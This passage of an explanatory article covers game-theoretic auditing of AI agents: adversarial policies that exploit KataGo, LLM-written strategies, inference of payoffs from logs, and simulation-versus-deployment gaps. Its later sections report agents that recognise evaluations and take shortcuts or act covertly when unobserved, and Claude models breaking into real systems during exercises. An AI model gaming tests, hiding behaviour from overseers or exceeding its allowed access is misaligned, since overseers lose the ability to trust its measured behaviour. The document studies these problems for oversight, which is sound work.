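Double oracle and fictitious play both start with A and then add C. In double oracle's equilibrium, both players choose C, and a player who switched to B would gain 2. Fictitious play mixes A and C equally, and the best deviation from that mix gains 1.5. This lower regret makes fictitious play appear to be ahead, although both methods have found the same strategies. In the next round, double oracle adds B and reaches the equilibrium of the full game. Fictitious play adds no new strategy, but its regret still falls to about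 1.37 because it now gives C twice the weight of A.

Applying the same solver to both sets of strategies fixes the problem. In the second round, the lowest regret of any mixture of A and C is about 1.22 for both methods. Wang, Ma and Wellman found that several published comparisons, including one from their own group, had not used the same solver for both sets.

When nobody can compute exact best responses, researchers often pool the strategies generated by all the methods and measure regret against the pool. This gives another lower bound on true regret, which may be tighter for one method than another. In a poker experiment where true regret was known, profiles from fictitious play had higher true regret than those from competing methods but lower regret against the pool. If two teams audit the same system and pool their strategies, a comparison of their results could be wrong for the same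 reason.

### An undiscovered weakness in Go programs

A striking example of omission error comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it.

Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit the program instead of imitating it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the program's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo and later against stronger ones, including versions that searched ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

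The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

Stopping the search after the first weakness would have given a false sense of security, because repeating the training against the patched program revealed a second, more serious one. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

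Training this cyclic adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Yet it loses to human amateurs, because its style of play works only against programs with this weakness.

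If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two copies of KataGo playing each other each earn 0.5 on average. A player who switched to the cyclic adversary would earn 0.973, so the regret of this profile is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. More games between copies of KataGo would have made the 0.5 estimate more precise without revealing how much a player could gain by switching.

People can use the weakness too. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot online without computer help, and even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with a two-stone advantage in July 2026, he lost one game before winning the next, as 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In August, former world champion Ke Jie said that deliberately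 foolish-looking play can now beat top programs, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He was speaking on a livestream, not reporting an experiment, but his claim fits the earlier results.

### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 the program beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%.

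Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. New adversaries defeated all three:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's or the new program's search |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 visits |
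| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 visits |

Each row involves a different adversary with a different amount of training, so the rows don't rank the defences. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports a 27% win rate at 65,536 visits for the adversary in the first row. A new adversary produced the higher figure in the second row, so that figure doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker.

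The nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest to what an auditor might do. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the program to beat the latest adversary and then trained an adversary to beat the improved program. The final program could beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, but it lost 42% of games to the last adversary, which had trained against it. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the program's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits.

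The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the compute they needed. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. PSRO might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they did not test this.

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautioned against reading much into which variant an adversary finds. A human who understands one variant can easily defend against the others, but the trained programs could not. The number of strategies an analyst has tried is therefore a poor measure of coverage, because nine adversaries may all use the same idea, and a defence against that idea may still fail against a new version of it.

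### Strategies written by language models

Reinforcement learning usually needs an enormous number of simulated games, and the networks it produces are hard to interpret. Language models offer another way to search for strategies. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of PSRO but has a language model write each new strategy as a program. The prompt contains the game's rules and either the code or a summary of the strategies in the current equilibrium. The method builds on LLM-PSRO, a 2025 demonstration by Bachrach and colleagues in which the model wrote several candidates but did not revise them based on results.

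Hennes and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared three levels of effort. The model either wrote a program in one attempt, revised it after seeing how it scored, or supplied variations for AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many programs in parallel. In one experiment the programs played matches of 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with six cards. The measure was the average loss per match against the most damaging of three test opponents:

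| How the method found new strategies | Loss to the most damaging test opponent |
|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 19.6 |
| Language model with revisions | 9.8 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 4.4 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 58.4 |

More search clearly produced strategies that were harder to beat. But 4.4 is a lower bound, and probably a loose one. One test opponent always called, and another folded whenever it could. The third played an equilibrium strategy for a single hand, which protects against losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. An opponent trained against the final program, as in the Go experiments, might win much more.

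In a second experiment, which used 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors matches, a version of the method that received no information about its opponents' strategies lost by an average of 614 to the test opponent, out of 43, that beat it most heavily. When the model read descriptions of the strategies it was meant to beat, a single attempt reduced that loss to 67. A language model asked in general terms for a good strategy is therefore a weak oracle, and the analyst should tell it what the other side is doing.

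Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that their model's training data probably included rock-paper-scissors strategies. The model would have less such knowledge to draw on in an unfamiliar simulator, so success in these games may overstate how well the method would find strategies elsewhere. But the model dates from 2025, and newer ones would probably write better programs. Because the strategies are readable code, an analyst can also check whether new ones use different ideas or repeat the same one.

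When the players are language models, the prompt is part of each player's strategy, so *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium over prompts. The possible deviations are then all the texts a player could put in the prompt. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to rewrite PSRO itself, including the rule that selects the training target.

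A language model playing a game will not necessarily find a best response. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a network game and a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce. The models tended to cooperate instead of playing a Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum, and their written reasoning centered on fairness.

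Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. A firm that raised its output to 4.5 would lower the price to 4.5 but earn 20.25. If every model in a study chose to produce 3, the estimated regret for a single round would be zero, but the true regret would be 2.25. In a repeated market, a rival's later response could cancel that gain, but the analyst would have to simulate the deviation to find out whether it does.

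### What a coverage statement can contain

Since the search is almost never complete, an analyst who reports a low regret should also report how thoroughly they looked for deviations. For the three-bidder auction described earlier, such a *coverage statement* might contain the following invented results:

- **Methods:** with two bidders fixed at 0.3, the analyst tried 100 other fractions, trained new bidders by reinforcement learning and had a language model write 50 bidding programs.
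- **Budget:** the training took 1,000 processor-hours.
- **Best deviation found:** a trained bidder gained 1.2 per auction.
- **Growth with effort:** the best gain was 0.4 after 10 hours of training, 0.8 after 100 and 1.2 after 1,000.

This search already shows that everyone bidding 0.3 is not an equilibrium. The gain rose by 0.4 each time the budget grew tenfold, with no sign of levelling off, so the true regret is probably above 1.2.

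Stronger strategies may still exist after an adversary's gains level off. The separately trained adversary in Tseng and colleagues' experiment stopped improving at a 4% win rate when the program used 4,096 visits. The last adversary from the main experiment beat the same program in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, where the program should be harder to beat. The plateau therefore reflected the limits of one search, so the statement should show a separate growth curve for each method.

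A reader could better judge an audit that found nothing if the statement compared its computing budget with the amount used to train the system, or with the amount someone looking for the weakness would be willing to use. The adversary that exploited KataGo's passing needed about 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while the cyclic adversary needed about 2,200. An auditor who used only 20 days of computing on the patched program could truthfully have reported finding nothing.

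Test results can also mislead if the designers have already used the same deviations to improve the system. After its nine rounds of defence, KataGo did well against the nine adversaries it had trained on but badly against a new one. A coverage statement should therefore report results from searches that the designers did not use to improve the system.

The deviation with the largest estimated gain also needs fresh runs. Suppose an analyst tests 100 deviations that all have a true gain of zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 0.25 on average, by chance. Re-estimating that deviation's gain from the fresh runs alone removes this bias.

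The analyst can test the search method on a system with a known weakness or on a game small enough to solve exactly. If the method misses the cyclic weakness in the 2022 version of KataGo, then finding nothing in another program provides little reassurance. Success is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would find a different kind of weakness.

A coverage statement can't give the probability that no better strategy exists. The strategies a search tries aren't a random sample of the possible ones, so even a thousand failures don't limit how common or how profitable better strategies could be. The exception is a simulator small enough for the analyst to compute an exact best response. With the other players' strategies fixed, this is a single-player problem, and its exact solution accounts for every deviation the simulator allows.

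## Inferring payoffs from recorded behaviour

The methods described so far need a simulator that can run any profile on request. Deployment logs contain only the choices the players made, usually without payoffs. *Inverse game theory* uses such records to infer which payoffs would make the observed play an equilibrium. Since the records come from the deployed game, the inferred payoffs would be free of simulation error.

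### Reading payoffs off an equilibrium

Suppose we don't know the payoffs of the inspection game. Complying earns the agent 0, an unchecked shortcut earns it g, and a checked one loses it p. The logs show that the overseer checks 10% of tasks and the agent takes the shortcut on 2%. If this is an equilibrium, the agent must be indifferent between its two options, so

0.9g − 0.1p = 0, which gives p = 9g.

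The overseer must also be indifferent between checking and not checking. A check therefore lowers its payoff by as much as the harm the check prevents on average. That is 2% of the harm from one missed shortcut, so a missed shortcut is 50 times as bad for it as a check. We can infer each player's payoffs from how often the other player takes each action, because those frequencies keep the first player indifferent.

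The analyst can recover only the ratios between payoffs. A gain of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.09 fits the behaviour as well as a gain of 1 with a penalty of 9, and payoffs of zero everywhere fit any behaviour. The sign is also uncertain, because an agent that lost 1 from an unchecked shortcut and gained 9 from a checked one would be indifferent at the same 10% check rate, although more checking would then encourage it to take shortcuts. The analyst has to exclude this case by assuming that g, the payoff from an unchecked shortcut, is positive.

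If the agent never takes a shortcut, the logs give only an inequality between the payoffs. At a 20% check rate, compliance is a best response if 0.8g − 0.2p ≤ 0, or p ≥ 4g. Any ratio p/g of at least 4 fits the logs, including the true value of 9 and values as high as 4,000. The inequality still supports some predictions. At a 30% check rate, the incentive margin, 0.3p − 0.7g, would be at least 0.5g, so the agent should keep complying. At 15%, the margin could be as low as −0.25g, so the agent might stop.

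This reasoning is circular in a way that matters for audits. The inequality p ≥ 4g means that the agent's margin at a 20% check rate is not negative, which is almost the claim under test. The analyst assumed this by treating the agent's behaviour as a best response, rather than establishing it from the logs.

An analyst can make a different mistake when the overseer has committed to a checking policy. If the analyst treats the overseer's checks on a fully compliant agent as equilibrium play, they would wrongly conclude that the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking, and therefore that checking does not reduce its payoff.

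### The feasible payoff set

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (ICML 2026), Barbara, Poiani and colleagues estimate the *feasible payoff set*, which contains all payoffs under which the observed behaviour would be an equilibrium. In their model, both players keep to fixed strategies, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the analyst sees independent pairs of actions. An estimated set is accurate to within ε if every game in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set whose payoffs each differ from the original game's by at most ε, and vice versa.

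If play is an exact equilibrium, no number of observations is enough in general. Their two-by-two example shows why. They state it in losses, but it translates easily into payoffs and oversight. Suppose the overseer checks every task, and compare two agents:

- The first always complies, so complying must pay at least as much as a checked shortcut.
- The second takes the shortcut with a tiny probability π, so the two options must pay exactly the same.

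If π is one in a million, a log of 1,000 tasks will look identical for both agents 99.9% of the time, yet their feasible sets are far apart. The first agent's set includes a payoff of 1 for complying and −1 for the shortcut. The closest member of the second agent's set has payoffs of 0 for both, so each payoff differs by 1 on a scale of length 2. A longer log doesn't solve the problem, because π could always be smaller.

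The set becomes learnable if every action that a player uses at all has at least some minimum probability π_min. With n actions per player and a failure probability of δ, the number of observations needed is then of the order of

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term covers the observations needed to find out which actions are in use, and the second covers those needed to estimate how often each is used. For two actions, π_min = 2%, δ = 5% and ε = 0.05, the terms are about 150 and 2,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. A simple method achieves it by computing the observed frequencies and returning every game in which they would form an equilibrium. But the assumption about π_min is demanding when misconduct is rare. If the agent might take a shortcut once in 100,000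 tasks, the first term rises to about 300,000.

The alternative is to assume only that each player's regret is at most α. An agent that always complies then has a margin of at least −α. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability π gives up π times the margin, so its margin is at most α/π. With α = 0.2 and π = 5%, that limit is 4, which excludes nothing because the margin cannot exceed 2. Rare shortcuts therefore no longer cause sudden jumps in the feasible set.

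A small tolerance, however, requires many more observations. The number needed is now of the order of (n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so α = 0.01 raises the 2,000 above to 200,000. The extra observations are needed for actions with a probability close to α. With α = 0.1, an agent that takes the shortcut on 5% of tasks could have a margin of up to 2, but at 6.5% the limit is 1.54, so the analyst has to tell these two rates apart. With α = 0.01, the corresponding rates are 0.5% and 0.65%, and telling them apart takes about ten times as many observations. A large tolerance needs less data but weakens the conclusion, since perfect compliance would then be compatible with a margin of −α.

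Barbara and colleagues don't cover players who are still learning, a case they leave to future work. Their results also don't apply to a reviewer whose attention fades during a session, because such a reviewer has no fixed check rate to estimate.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

More data makes the estimate of the feasible set more accurate but does not shrink the set itself. Shrinking it requires further assumptions.

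*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows how all payoffs can be built from a few parameters. Each parameter is the value of one outcome to a player, and the player's payoff is the sum of the values of the outcomes that occur. Linear programming finds values that fit a known *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which nobody gains by departing from the action a mediator recommends to them. Nash equilibria are a special case. The analyst can also combine several games in one program, for example when the same drivers choose routes on days with different roads closed. The analyst must know which outcomes matter to which players. Inferring this as well is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

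To rule out all-zero payoffs, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the parameters to sum to 1. In the inspection game, this constraint can produce the wrong payoffs. If complying is worth 0 and the agent is indifferent at a 10% check rate, the only values that sum to 1 are −1/8 for an unchecked shortcut and 9/8 for a checked one, which describe an agent that prefers detection. Setting the gain from an unchecked shortcut to 1 instead avoids the problem.

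Omitting a parameter distorts the estimates of the others. If the effort of complying lowers the agent's payoff by 1, while the gain and penalty are still 1 and 9, the agent is indifferent at a check rate of 20% instead of 10%. An analyst who assumed that compliance takes no effort would infer a penalty of four times the gain instead of nine. Recent work still relies on such assumptions. For instance, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) treats payoffs as weighted sums of known features.

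Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, make the same assumption about features but aim to predict play. They require the predicted play to have no more regret than the observed play, whatever the weights on the features. Many predictions satisfy this, so they choose the one with *maximum entropy*, which is the closest to uniform that the constraint permits. They tested the method on seven simulated drivers with four routes each, which makes over 16,000 possible outcomes. It came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, whereas counting outcomes needed about 10,000 to overtake it.

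The fitted model also transferred to altered versions of the game, such as ones with a new highway or an extra driver. Its prediction error was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic model, 6.8 for uniform guessing and 2.7 for the true distribution. The result is impressive, but the method's main assumptions were true by construction, because the simulated drivers played an approximate equilibrium and had preferences that were weighted sums of the known features. Maximum entropy is also a sensible rule for forecasting under uncertainty, but it provides no evidence about which payoffs are the real ones.

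*Quantal response* assumes that players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) credits the equilibrium version to McKelvey and Palfrey. In its usual form, the agent takes the shortcut with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ × margin)),

where λ measures how sharply it responds to payoffs. If it takes the shortcut on 2% of tasks at a 20% check rate, λ × margin must be ln 49, or 3.89. One check rate can't reveal more than this product. But suppose the agent takes the shortcut on 12.5% of tasks when the check rate is 15%. There the product is ln 7, or 1.95, and solving the two equations together gives p = 9g.

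An agent that always chose the better option would comply at both rates, so its behaviour would show only that p ≥ 5.7g. Mistakes can therefore make payoffs easier to learn. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for games in which one player commits first, as an overseer does by announcing a check rate. The result depends on mistakes having the assumed cause. If the agent takes shortcuts because it misreads some instructions, the frequency of the shortcuts doesn't help to estimate its payoffs.

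Methods based on *no-regret learning* do not assume that play has reached an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that a player's average payoff over the whole record is at most ε below what its best single strategy would have earned. They then compute all combinations of ε and the player's private value that fit the record.

Suppose an agent gains g = 1 from a shortcut that goes unchecked and loses p = 9 from one that is checked, and overseers check 20% of tasks. The agent takes the shortcut on its first 100 tasks, learns that complying is better, and complies on the next 900. An analyst who knew g and treated the overall 10% shortcut rate as equilibrium play would infer p = 4g = 4. The no-regret method, with an allowed error of 0.1, gives a range for p from 3.4 to 9, which is wide but includes the true value.

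Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's search advertising auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. On a constant fraction of each advertiser's listings, the error was tiny, as if the bids were best responses. On the majority, the error was well above zero, which suggests that advertisers were still learning. For AI agents, the assumption of learning fits a model in training better than a deployed model with fixed weights, which can't learn from one task to the next unless it has memory.

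Real logs may not be consistent with any payoffs. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, therefore look for the payoffs that minimise the players' total gain from deviating. In a simulated market with noisy and inconsistent data, their estimates stayed accurate while an established type of method produced degenerate ones.

### Payoffs fitted to language models

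Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o played 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, including trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. They fitted a payoff function to its choices, with weights for several social motives, and compared it with estimates for people. The model's aversion to being ahead of the other player was 0.67, against 0.24 for people. Its aversion to being behind was 0.18, close to the human 0.16.

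These numbers are hard to interpret, despite their apparent precision, because a payoff function is supposed to summarize how choices respond to payoffs, and the model's choices hardly responded to the payoffs in the games. If a model cooperates almost regardless of the payoffs, a large weight on fairness may show only that it cooperates. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that a few parameters can summarize any set of choices, so a fitted profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour in games that weren't used to fit it.

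*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* fits a payoff that adds two terms to a model's own profit: the other players' profits, weighted by θ, and a penalty for choosing quantities far from theirs. While the other players cooperate, θ falls in proportion to the rounds remaining, and it drops to nearly zero once one of them stops. When the prompt told models to maximize profit for the current round only, they played the ordinary equilibrium. The study derived its rules for updating the weights on both terms from the models' written reasoning and from the same games that the rules explain, so the close fit isn't an independent test.

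Wording can change the estimates a great deal. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in high-stakes stories, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. When shown only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time on average.

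For example, suppose cooperation lowers a model's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 5. Cooperating then implies a θ above 0.4 and defecting implies one below it, so no single value fits a model that cooperates in the story and defects in the bare table.

Removing a story is a severe test because it takes away moral context as well as changing the wording. A milder test kept the stories and added the payoffs as numbers. Across 14 models, equilibrium play in two types of game rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that maximized total welfare fell by 10.6. Welfare-maximizing choices fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family but hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. In games where both players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options reduced success by 10.5 points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for some of the more advanced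 models.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to changing only the wording. It described the incentives of a bluffing game in three ways intended to be equivalent. The estimated tendency to bluff shifted substantially, and by different amounts for the two models tested. With ten games per condition, these results support a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size.

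Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied all the penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This leaves the equilibria unchanged, but quantal response predicts that players will choose the better option more often when the stakes are higher, and in any single round that option is defection. As the stakes rose, Mistral Large defected more, GPT-4o defected less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

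They also trained a classifier to recognise four standard strategies and applied it to ten-round games between language models. The labels varied with the language of the prompt, but the paper's main text associates the most unconditional defection with Arabic and its appendix with English, so the pattern is hard to interpret. A more basic problem is that different strategies can produce the same record. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, the record fits both "always cooperate" and "tit for tat", which differ only in that "tit for tat" retaliates after a defection.

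On this evidence, fitted payoffs describe a model under a particular prompt. Some models are much steadier than others, and newer ones may be steadier still, but an analyst can't assume that an estimate will hold when the prompt is reworded. Repeating the fit with several equivalent descriptions of the game is an easy way to check.

### Incentives and trained habits

Even if a fit held up under every rewording, it would not show why the agent behaves as it does. Two agents might both comply on every task at a 20% check rate, one because it expects to lose by taking shortcuts at that rate, and the other because training made compliance so habitual that it would comply even if nobody checked. Their logs are identical, so inverse game theory gives the same estimate for both, a penalty of at least four times the gain. But if the check rate falls to 5%, only the first agent will start taking shortcuts.

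In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four open-weight models play all 144 two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. Two of the models were Qwen2.5 before and after instruction tuning. These two made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and quantal response fits gave them similar sensitivity to payoffs, 2.04 and 1.92.

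Ferraz and colleagues then looked inside the networks for a signal that tracked how strongly the payoffs favoured one action, and found one in both the tuned and untuned versions. After controlling for the payoffs, they found that the tuned version chose the action that theory prescribes about 5 percentage points more often when the signal was one standard deviation stronger. They detected no such link in the untuned version. Artificially strengthening the signal shifted the preferences of both versions, but had a larger effect on the tuned one.

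This shows that nearly identical choices, with nearly identical fitted parameters, can come from different internal processes, which might respond differently to a change in incentives that the logs don't contain. However, the link in the tuned model is modest, and there was only one such pair of models. The result also doesn't show that the untuned model acted from habit, since its choices followed the payoffs.

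Logs can still be misleading when the check rate varies, because overseers usually have reasons for checking some tasks more than others. Suppose reviewers check 30% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and the agent takes shortcuts on 6% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones regardless of the check rate. In the combined log, shortcuts are six times as common on the tasks that reviewers check three times as often. An analyst who ignored difficulty would conclude that checking encourages shortcuts.

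### Randomly varied check rates

Assigning check rates at random removes this problem, because hard and easy tasks are then equally likely to get each rate. Any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the rate itself. Using the inspection game's payoffs, this is how often three types of agent would take the shortcut:

| Announced check rate | Always picks the better option | Quantal response (λ = 3.89) | Fixed habit |
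|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 87.5% | 2% |
| 15% | 0% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The quantal and habitual agents look the same at a 20% checking rate. At 15% they differ enough that about 100 observed tasks at each rate would usually separate them. An overseer who learns of shortcuts only by checking would need about 670 tasks to get 100 observations at the 15% rate. Fitting a quantal response model to the habitual agent's constant 2% shortcut rate would also give a sensible result, that a shortcut lowers this agent's payoff by the same amount whether or not anyone checks.

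*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) provides the closest theoretical support. It gives an algorithm that lets an outside party learn players' payoffs by varying payments and signals, if the players are no-regret learners. Experiments in live auctions similarly vary bids on purpose. The design has to meet further conditions for AI oversight.

The rate has to be in the agent's prompt or memory. Otherwise, behaviour that doesn't change with the rate might reflect ignorance of it rather than habit. If the agent remembers earlier tasks, the analyst should assign a single rate to each project so that experience at one rate doesn't influence behaviour at another.

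Stating the check rate in a prompt brings back the problem of wording, because an agent might have learned to behave well whenever a prompt emphasizes checks, without weighing gains against penalties. Varying the penalty along with the check rate can reveal this. A 20% check rate with a penalty of 9 and a 10% rate with a penalty of 19 both give a margin of 1.0. An agent that responds to payoffs should take shortcuts equally often in both cases, while one that responds to the stated check rate would take more at 10%.

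The experiment can also be harmful. With the quantal agent in the table, the overseer loses an average of 1.0 per task at a 20% check rate, about 5.5 at 15% and about 42 at 5%. Low check rates provide the most information about whether checking deters the agent, but they also let through the most harm. An analyst can limit the damage by using low rates only on harmless tasks or in a sandbox, but must then show that the agent would behave the same way on real tasks.

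## Differences between simulation and deployment

Varying the check rate in a sandbox shows how an agent responds to incentives there. Applying the result to real tasks requires knowing how the sandbox differs from them. The agent may act differently when deployed, the simulated overseer may be more attentive than a real one, and the sandbox may lack options or obstacles that the agent will meet in deployment.

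### Bias that more runs can't remove

Suppose every expected payoff in the simulated game is within β of the matching payoff in the deployed game. Each estimate is within ε of the simulated payoff, so

|estimate − deployed payoff| ≤ |estimate − simulated payoff| + |simulated payoff − deployed payoff| ≤ ε + β.

The containment result for sampling error therefore holds for deployment only if ε is replaced with ε + β. In the five-by-five game with payoffs between 0 and 1, 1,521 runs per profile gave ε = 0.05. If β is 0.10, the total error is 0.15. Sixteen times as many runs, about 24,300 per profile, lower it only to 0.1125, and no number of runs lowers it below 0.10. Even with perfect estimates of the simulated game, a profile that passes the test could have a deployed regret of 4β, or 0.4. The 95% confidence level covers only ε, so the analyst must measure β separately or assume a value.

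The incentive margin is the difference between two payoffs, so a bias of up to β in each payoff can move the margin by up to 2β if the two errors have opposite signs. In the inspection game at a 20% check rate, the margin is 1.0, so it is sure to stay positive only if β is below 0.5. If the simulated tasks are too easy and raise both payoffs by 0.3, the margin doesn't change. The harmful errors are those that affect one option more than the other, as when a simulated reviewer catches more shortcuts than a real one.

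A break-even value for one doubtful assumption is often more useful than a general β. If a check finds a shortcut with probability d and the agent keeps its gain when the check misses, the margin at check rate c is 10cd − 1. At a 20% check rate, the claim holds as long as reviewers find more than half of the shortcuts in the work they check, and an analyst can look for evidence of whether they do.

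Deployment logs help to measure β, but mostly for what the agent already does. If the agent nearly always complies, half of the margin stays unchecked. The bound also covers only options that exist in both games.

### Agents that recognise tests

An agent might comply when a task looks like a test and take a shortcut otherwise. In a simulator that always looks like a test, it gets the same score as an agent that always complies, so the analyst observes only one of its two strategies.

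Let q be the share of rollouts in which the agent recognises the test. Then

measured shortcut rate = q × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't).

If the agent recognises 96% of tests (q = 96%), and its rate is 0 in those tests and 50% elsewhere, the measured rate is 2%. An overseer who relied on that figure and never checked in deployment would lose an average of 25 per task, rather than the 1 that the measured rate implies.

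The 96% is a real measurement from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave the same even if it does believe it, so the 2% example is an extreme case.

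Another measurement, made for the system card of Mythos 5.2, comes closer to behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of which way the choices changed or by how much. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, an analyst can't correct a measured shortcut rate for test awareness.

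*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by Hobbhahn (2025), described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found this awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

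A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how quickly the effect can appear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Shortcut rate without the line | Shortcut rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
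| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. But the 34% may still be too low as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 does when it suspects nothing, because the model may recognise some honeypots without being told. If it did so in half of the runs and then cheated 7% of the time, its rate in the other half would have to be 61%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw, although it almost never cheated in most of peralice's honeypots.

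Safety evaluations can make agents look worse than they are in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and compared safety evaluations with similar situations in OpenAI's production data. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect. A false description shifted results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

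These results may not conflict, since the models differ and peralice's extra line partly gave away what the benchmark measured. Together, they mean that an analyst can't assume the sign of β. A sensible precaution is to run each agent in three versions of the simulation, one with no added cue, one with a notice that it is being tested, and one with a statement of the test's purpose, and to enter each version as a separate row. If the margin changes sign between rows, the simulator can't settle the claim. If the sign stays the same, the result is robust to those cues, though the unmodified version will still contain cues that nobody noticed.

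### Agents that take real systems for simulated ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to each prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The deployed game therefore included the option of using the internet, which the claimed game excluded.

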